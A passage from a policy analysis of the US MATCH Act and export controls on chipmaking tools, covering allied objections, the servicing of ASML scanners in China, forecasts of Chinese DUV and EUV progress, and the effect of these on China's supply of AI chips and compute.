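Within 60 days of the Act becoming law, US agencies would have to identify the equipment and fabs it covers. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the Senate version allows up to 90 more under certain conditions (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies' products. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would end around the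 end of May 2027 and a full extension would end in late August. Chinese fabs could use those months to stock up on scanners and parts, as they did before earlier restrictions.

Congress has softened its proposed limits on servicing. American toolmakers already cannot maintain equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The bills introduced in the U.S. Congress in April would have required licences for such work and set a policy of refusing them. Later that month, a substitute text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept a presumption of refusal for exports to the listed fabs but required only a licence for servicing. Under the final version, companies will apparently need American permission to service restricted tools but will not face an outright ban, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

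Eastland's sources say that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. The final text is not yet public, and its list of fabs or tools could still differ from the April version.

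### Objections from the allies

The Dutch government has lobbied against the Act. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters on a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that the Netherlands was working to stop it from passing. ASML's finance chief has also criticised the Act. The company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025.

The European Commission objects mainly to the method. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on each other, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The Act could also hurt ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. When European officials complained to the White House, it replied that the initiative had come from Congress. Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor in the Senate, has refused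 to soften it for the sake of European industry.

These objections matter for complementary tools because the allies would have to enforce the new rules. ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American technology, so the United States can pressure them. But American officials would find it hard to check from a distance whether a Japanese overlay tool went to a 28 nm production line or to a scanner test, and an allied government that had accepted the rules reluctantly might not check carefully.

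### Fewer working lines

If the United States refuses most servicing licences, Chinese developers could lose some of the lines they test on. CNAS argues that a servicing cut-off would significantly degrade China's fleet of immersion machines within a year, citing an expert who says ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop working altogether within a year.

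ChinaTalk itself doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, and if the companies left, those engineers would still be in China, probably on higher pay. Parts would be a greater problem. For example, the lasers in immersion scanners wear out, and it is unclear whether the two main suppliers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, could still deliver new ones. RSLaser might eventually offer a Chinese replacement.

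Tokyo Electron may matter as much as ASML for testing scanners, because it makes most of the world's tracks and a fab could not test any scanner without a working track. A fab that lost an ASML scanner could still test a Chinese one in its place.

### More demand for Chinese scanners

The Act would also give fabs a stronger reason to try Chinese scanners. In the model, this happens when the number of ASML scanners falls from 12 to eight and the other tools stay in place. The Act could leave a large gap in supply, since China imported 89 immersion scanners in 2025 and Aishengna plans to build only about 20 in 2027. Fabs would probably want more machines than Aishengna could make, so the company could choose the customers with the best test lines and ask for more wafers and data in return.

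*Lithography War* (2026), by an engineer who writes under the pseudonym @lithos_graphein, concludes from this that the United States should let some exports continue. It argues that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but that Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs because good technology alone does not persuade a fab to switch. As long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, it says, no Chinese company will get its scanners into them either.

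The tests at SMIC are evidence against the strong form of this argument. They were under way in 2025, when China was importing about 90 ASML scanners a year, so imports evidently did not prevent them. But testing a scanner is a much smaller commitment than placing a large order, and @lithos_graphein may well be right that fabs would buy few Chinese scanners while they could still import foreign ones.

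### Machines and staff left behind

@lithos_graphein has a more serious objection to the Act. If ASML had to stop servicing its roughly 350 immersion scanners in China, worth over $25 billion, Aishengna would probably take over servicing them. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and collect the data the scanners generate as they run, which even the fabs that own them cannot see. ASML uses these data to improve its own machines, so Aishengna would gain something close to the years of production experience it lacks.

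Records from hundreds of ASML scanners could show engineers which parts fail, how the machines drift and how ASML corrects them, without exposing any test wafers. They could also spare a developer some of the slow comparisons that weak metrology makes necessary. But the data describe ASML's machines, and a Chinese scanner with different lenses and stages will have different faults. It is also uncertain whether Aishengna could read the data without ASML's help.

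No one would learn to make a scanner's lenses by dismantling it. Chinese fabs have owned ASML immersion machines for more than ten years, but Yuliangsheng reportedly still uses lenses from Zeiss. A retired ASML scanner might be more useful as a source of parts. If fabs began to scrap machines they could not maintain, developers could reuse the lenses and build more prototypes than the second-hand market now allows.

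CNAS expects the opposite effect on staff. China has a limited number of experienced lithography engineers, and if ASML left, many of them would have to keep old machines running instead of developing new ones. Both accounts could be right at different times. In the first year or two, fabs would lose production every day a scanner was out of service, so repairs would come first and tests of Chinese prototypes would probably suffer. Later, the engineers who had learned to maintain ASML's machines would be better at building their own.

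This depends on how completely ASML withdraws. If ASML needs a licence but usually gets one, it will keep its staff and data. A licence that covers 28 nm fabs but not SMIC's advanced ones would mean a partial withdrawal, and would put Aishengna's engineers in charge of the machines at the advanced fabs, which are the most useful for testing.

### Lithography first or broad controls

Several research groups want the United States and its allies to concentrate export controls on immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute proposes to define restricted scanners by what they can do rather than by the buyer's stated use, refuse sales to all of China, and stop servicing capable machines already there. CNAS also wants a countrywide ban and an end to servicing, and would bring in Germany, which supplies the optics. The Center for Technology and Statecraft would ban all immersion sales and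 restrict parts and maintenance at advanced fabs.

Their shared reason is that scanners are the hardest tools for China to replace. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told ChinaTalk that China will not make good enough immersion scanners in large numbers until the 2030s. Brown accepts that shortages of etching and deposition tools also limit China today, but expects Chinese companies to overcome them sooner. The centre therefore assumes in its estimates of future Chinese output that scanners are the only limit. Khan similarly predicted in 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

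Supporters of broad controls, such as the members of Congress who wrote to the government in February 2026, do not want to rely on controlling one kind of tool. Broad controls provide the insurance that Khan described in 2021 and also make multipatterning harder. But they give Chinese toolmakers a protected market for products they can nearly make already. For this reason, ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act could speed up the switch to Chinese etching and deposition tools.

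If Brown is right about the order in which China will replace foreign tools, controls on complementary tools will limit the testing of EUV scanners less over time. By the time a Chinese EUV machine is ready for short loops at 5 nm, Chinese etchers may be good enough to process the wafers. Foreign metrology and inspection tools may take longer to replace, so controls on overlay tools, electron-beam inspection and EUV mask inspection would probably hinder testing for longer than controls on ordinary etchers. Allied companies would also lose less revenue from these controls, because a fab buys fewer of these instruments.

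Controls on scanner components might hinder Chinese developers, who need lenses and other parts before they can test anything, more than either approach. The American Enterprise Institute recommends extending controls to vital components, mainly to stop China from importing a restricted scanner in pieces, but it would leave this to later legislation.

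## What a delay would mean for the supply of AI chips

If engineers take longer to find a scanner's faults, fabs wait longer for a machine they can use in production. In the meantime, they make AI chips on the ASML scanners they already own and any more they can still buy. A delay to a Chinese immersion machine could therefore limit how many AI chips China makes, while a delay to an EUV machine would mainly limit how good those chips are. Either way, Chinese companies would have less computing power for training and running AI models. The effect could be small if something else, such as a memory shortage, already limits the number of chips, or if Chinese companies can get computing power from abroad.

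### Dating Chinese progress from ASML's history

AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese immersion machines will make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production, and when Chinese EUV machines will do so at 5 nm or better. It takes the time ASML and its customers needed and adds it to a Chinese starting date.

One version of the method uses the history of the whole industry. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips made with immersion machines in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when SMEE began, gives 2032. The later date, 2038, starts from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, 27 years before the TSMC chips, and adds those 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable machine. For EUV, the forecast uses the 23 years from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's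 own effort could date from 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or from about 2021, when Huawei took a central role.

The other version matches Chinese prototypes to ASML products. AI Futures Project judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion machine was about as advanced as ASML's 2007 machines. Counting from 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to use such scanners commercially. The forecast compares the Shenzhen EUV prototype to ASML's alpha demo tool as it was in either 2006 or 2008.

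| Milestone | Basis | Years needed | China's starting date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Industry history | 30 or 27 | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Product history | 8 or 11 | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Industry history | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Product history | 12 or 14 | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

AI Futures Project presents these dates as a starting point and expects forecasters to adjust them. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. ASML, for example, tried liquid xenon in its light source before it settled on tin. Chinese developers can also hire former ASML staff, draw on state money and use AI to write software and simulate experiments. Better simulation might replace some test wafers, although engineers need good measurements from real wafers to check a simulation. China could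 also be slower because its suppliers are weaker, its fabs are less experienced and export controls restrict complementary tools.

Access to an ASML machine might also help. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence was public by late July, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that engineers could learn about components and some design choices from such a machine, but would not gain ASML's experience of making the whole system work, its supplier relationships or its ability to maintain the machines. If the machine ran, however, Chinese engineers could use it in testing to expose the other half of a split lot, which they cannot do for EUV today.

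### Weaknesses of the method

With only one company to go by, it is hard to tell how much of the time came from technical difficulty and how much from customers' plans. ASML had a scanner good enough for 7 nm three years before TSMC sold 7 nm chips. Chinese fabs would probably be in more of a hurry.

The dates also depend on which ASML machine a Chinese prototype resembles. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. If Yuliangsheng's prototype was closer to that machine than to those of 2007, the forecast becomes 2039 instead of 2036. For EUV, the comparison seems to overstate China's progress. ASML's alpha demo tools were printing patterns by early 2006, but the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed a wafer by the summer of 2026. If it prints its first pattern in 2027 and then needs the same 14 years, China will reach commercial 5 nm production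 in 2041.

ASML's partners could buy any etcher or microscope on the market, so the baseline includes no delay from export controls. Forecasters who think the controls matter have to add one. But the baseline already includes some time lost to immature processes, because good EUV processes did not exist in 2006. The industry developed resists, masks and etching recipes while ASML was developing the scanner. China may be able to copy part of that work.

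### Forecasts of different milestones

The bank UBS judged from patents on light sources and lasers that Chinese lithography in 2026 was roughly where ASML stood in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. UBS expects China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, but not to have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within ten. Patents are an indirect measure, because they show what a company is researching but give little evidence of how well its machines run, and a secret state project may publish few of them.

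The forecast for immersion machines sounds much more optimistic than AI Futures Project's, but both could be right because the immersion forecast concerns an easier milestone. A company can build many scanners that are not accurate enough for 7 nm chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* reports that Aishengna's first machines are mainly for 28 nm chips.

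Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" is vague, since ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

The Chinese project's official target is earlier still. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government wanted working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's alpha demo tool contributed to working test chips in 2008, 12 years before TSMC began commercial 5 nm production. If China meets its 2028 target and then progresses at ASML's pace, it will reach commercial 5 nm production in 2040, well within AI Futures Project's range.

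| Forecast or target | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| UBS | High-volume manufacture of immersion machines | 2028–2031 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7 nm production with Chinese immersion machines | 2032–2038 |
| UBS | Viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | After about 2036 |
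| AI Futures Project | Commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 |

China has missed earlier targets, including the 2015 roadmap's date for immersion machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reported that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with EUV by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. @lithos_graphein goes further than most sceptics and rejects even 2030 as a date for advanced immersion machines.

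### A sensitivity exercise on slower testing

None of these forecasts estimates how much of the delay would come from controls on complementary tools. The following exercise uses invented inputs to estimate how large the effect could be.

This estimate starts from the midpoints of AI Futures Project's product-history ranges, 2038 for EUV and mid-2034 for immersion DUV. Suppose tests requiring deposition, etching or metrology tools take up five of the 13 years to commercial EUV and four of the nine and a half years to commercial immersion DUV at 7 nm, and that poor tools make those tests take 10, 30 or 50 per cent longer.

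If nothing else can go on during the tests, the whole of the extra time delays the scanner. But engineers can improve the optics and the light source while they test, and this work may take longer than the tests themselves. In that case the tests have some slack:

added years = testing years × slowdown − slack

The result cannot be less than zero. The table assumes a slack of one year when the work overlaps.

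| Tests take | EUV, no overlap | EUV, overlap | Immersion DUV, no overlap | Immersion DUV, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 0.5 years | 0 | 0.4 years | 0 |
| 30% longer | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
| 50% longer | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |

The largest EUV delay in the table moves the date from 2038 to the middle of 2040. That is substantial but much smaller than the seven years between AI Futures Project's earliest and latest dates for EUV. So if a Chinese EUV machine entered production in 2040, outsiders could not tell from the date whether the controls had slowed its testing.

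A slowdown of 50 per cent is not extreme. In the earlier example of overlay tests, a line with poor tools needed about 260 wafers per group after splitting its lots, roughly 70 per cent more than the 150 or so that a line with good tools would need if it split its lots the same way. Extra wafers do not always take extra time, because a fab can process many at once. For immersion machines, a slowdown near 10 per cent seems more likely, because SMIC has imported tools and can compare the machines with ASML scanners. That would probably mean a delay of a few months at most.

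The exercise doesn't apply to a tool that is missing altogether. If no Chinese fab has an etcher that works with thin EUV resist, the tests that need one cannot start. In the EUV case without overlap, those tests would begin around 2033. If an adequate Chinese etcher arrived in 2031, there would be no delay, but if it arrived in 2035, the tests would start two years late. AMEC and its competitors therefore have several years to solve the problem before it delays the scanner. The same applies to inspection tools for EUV masks, where China is further behind.

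### How many chips a scanner can support

The most detailed estimate of what China's scanners could produce comes from *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage*, the Center for Technology and Statecraft report that also counted the 343 scanners. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, who wrote the CSET studies of 2019 and 2021, estimate in the report that one NXT:1980i could support the yearly production of over 100,000 AI chips equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to World Journal's *美智庫籲美及盟友 「全面禁止」向中國出口DUV設備*. This holds only if the fab has enough other equipment.

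A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month and each 7 nm wafer needs 40, as in the previous section, it can handle 30,000 wafers a year. With nine working dies per wafer, the low estimate for Ascend chips, and two dies in each 910C, that is enough for 135,000 processors. About a quarter fail during packaging, when the manufacturer joins the dies and memory into one unit, according to industry sources cited in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. That leaves about 100,000. With 24 working dies per wafer, the same scanner would support about 270,000.

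If each of China's 270 NXT:1980i machines can support 100,000 such chips a year, together they could in principle support 27 million. Actual output is far lower, partly because most of the machines make other things. For now, a delay to Chinese immersion scanners therefore reduces China's supply of AI chips only slightly. The loss would grow if fabs had already moved most of their ASML machines to AI chips, or if the MATCH Act stopped imports and the existing machines wore out.

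Chinese scanners could also increase the supply of AI chips before they can print 7 nm layers. A 28 nm fab could use them to replace its ASML NXT:1980i machines, which a more advanced fab could then take over. If Aishengna delivered 20 scanners that each did half the work of an NXT:1980i, they would free ten ASML machines, enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips a year. The advanced fab would still need the other tools, and the owners of the ASML machines would have to agree to give them up. But engineers can qualify a scanner for 28 nm on a mature line, where controls on complementary tools have little effect on testing. These controls may therefore hardly delay the first milestone that affects the number of AI chips.

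EUV matters more for quality. Without it, fabs have to rely on multipatterning, which lowers the yield, slows production and raises costs, as CNAS (2025) notes. As a rule of thumb, a new node doubles the number of transistors in the same area, so a fab needs about two 7 nm wafers to match one 5 nm wafer. China has to make up the difference with extra wafers, memory and electricity every year that EUV is late. The loss would be small at first, because a new EUV programme would have only a few machines.

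### The limit set by China's existing scanners

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria put China's stock of Chinese-designed chips at around one million H100-equivalents in October 2026, compared with more than 30 million for the United States. These are median estimates, and Zakaria called everyone's numbers hazy. The Chinese figure excludes the Nvidia chips that China has imported.

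Brown told ChinaTalk that China's existing scanners could not close this gap. Even if China moved all of them to its most advanced fabs and used them only for AI chips, it would make about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035. China might come close to parity in ten years if it kept importing scanners at the rate of 2024 and 2025 and gave priority to AI, and if American production leveled off.

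Scanners are the only limit on output in the estimate, on the assumption that China learns to make all the etching and deposition equipment it needs. If it does not, it will still make less than a tenth as many AI chips as the United States. For example, if it had enough of this equipment for only half the wafers its scanners could expose, it would make about a twentieth as many. More scanners, imported or Chinese-made, would then not increase output, and a delay in testing Chinese scanners would not reduce it.

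Controls on complementary tools can therefore limit the supply of AI chips directly, by leaving fabs without enough equipment to process their wafers. This effect doesn't depend on how engineers test scanners, and it begins much sooner than the indirect effect of delayed testing. McGuire (2025) told Congress that American equipment controls had already slowed China's advanced chipmaking, despite large gaps in the controls. If Chinese companies later make enough good etching and deposition tools for 7 nm production, the direct effect will fade and scanners will become the main limit. But engineers will then be able to use the same tools to test immersion scanners, so the indirect effect will fade too.

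EUV is the exception, since China could have enough etchers to keep all its immersion scanners running and still lack the few special ones that an EUV developer needs. In that situation, the argument about testing matters most in its own right.

### Memory and other limits

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. If memory is scarce, as projected for 2026 in the analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, additional processor dies cannot become finished AI chips.

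Making this memory also requires immersion scanners. Brown says an NXT:1980i is good enough for HBM2E and perhaps for some HBM3, the types that Huawei's chips use. So processors and memory have to share the available scanners, and a Chinese scanner that worked only in a memory fab could still increase the supply of AI chips. CXMT, which is due to receive one of Aishengna's first machines, may matter as much to that supply as SMIC.

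Packaging and yield can also matter more than the number of scanners. If Huawei lost 10 per cent of its processors in packaging instead of 25 per cent, it would have a fifth more finished chips from the same wafers. Raising the number of working dies per wafer from nine to 24 would increase output far more. Better etching, deposition and metrology tools would help raise yield, so controls on those tools probably also reduce the number of chips China can make from each wafer.

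A Chinese EUV machine would not end China's dependence on imports either. Chinese companies have barely begun to develop EUV resist, and AI Futures Project notes that a domestic scanner that relied on Japanese resist would still be vulnerable to export controls. Chip designers also need specialised software, much of it American. CSIS expects Huawei to find this software harder to replace than Android, because Huawei could build its phone software on open-source code but has little comparable to start from for chip design.

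### Imported chips and remote access

Chinese companies can also get compute from imported chips. In an older projection, CSIS expected China to own about 4.6 million AI processors by the end of 2025, made up of 2.7 million Nvidia models designed for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei processors. These totals combine chips of very different power and leave out smuggled ones, so they are not comparable with the figures in H100-equivalents, but they suggest how much imports can matter. If Washington allowed a million more H100-class chips into China, that would add as much to Chinese compute as all the domestic chips in Zakaria's estimate.

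Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Zakaria and a colleague calculated that these companies could use almost another million H100-equivalents in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American restrictions on such remote use came in November 2026, after this calculation, and may reduce that number.

The United States can cut off some of these sources of compute more easily than others. Brown argues that it can end remote access at any time but loses control over an exported chip once the chip is delivered. It has very little control over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. A delay to Chinese scanners therefore matters more if the United States restricts China's chip imports and remote access. If it allows both, Chinese companies can make up for some of the lost chips, but they would then depend on a supply that may stop.

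China's total compute is also an imperfect measure of what it can do in AI. CSIS argues that one Chinese laboratory with enough chips could match the leading American ones even if China as a whole had far fewer chips than the United States. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 processors at the time, a number China could already assemble. CSIS also cited estimates that training a single leading model could take millions of processors by 2030. At that scale, China would find it much harder to make up for a shortage of domestic chips by concentrating them in one place.

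### When extra years would matter

The value of a delay depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project estimates that commercial EUV production in China will begin in 2037 at the earliest. If the AI systems with the greatest economic or military effects arrive before then, moving that date to 2039 will not affect who builds them. A delay to immersion machines in the early 2030s could matter more, but controls on complementary tools probably affect those machines less.

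@lithos_graphein thinks that time favours the United States in any case, because the chips China can make with its current machines will gradually become obsolete. Their performance will fall behind that of newer chips, but they can still run AI models, and China can use more of them if it has enough electricity.

Extra years could also give governments time to build controls into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines devices that would count a chip's calculations or help to verify an international agreement on AI. Such devices are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that the time left to introduce them is shrinking. He cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in early 2027, they would be in wide use between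 mid-2032 and early 2035. This range falls before all of AI Futures Project's dates for Chinese EUV but overlaps with its dates for 7 nm immersion machines. Chinese fabs make Huawei's current chips, and foreign governments could not require counters in these chips without China's agreement.
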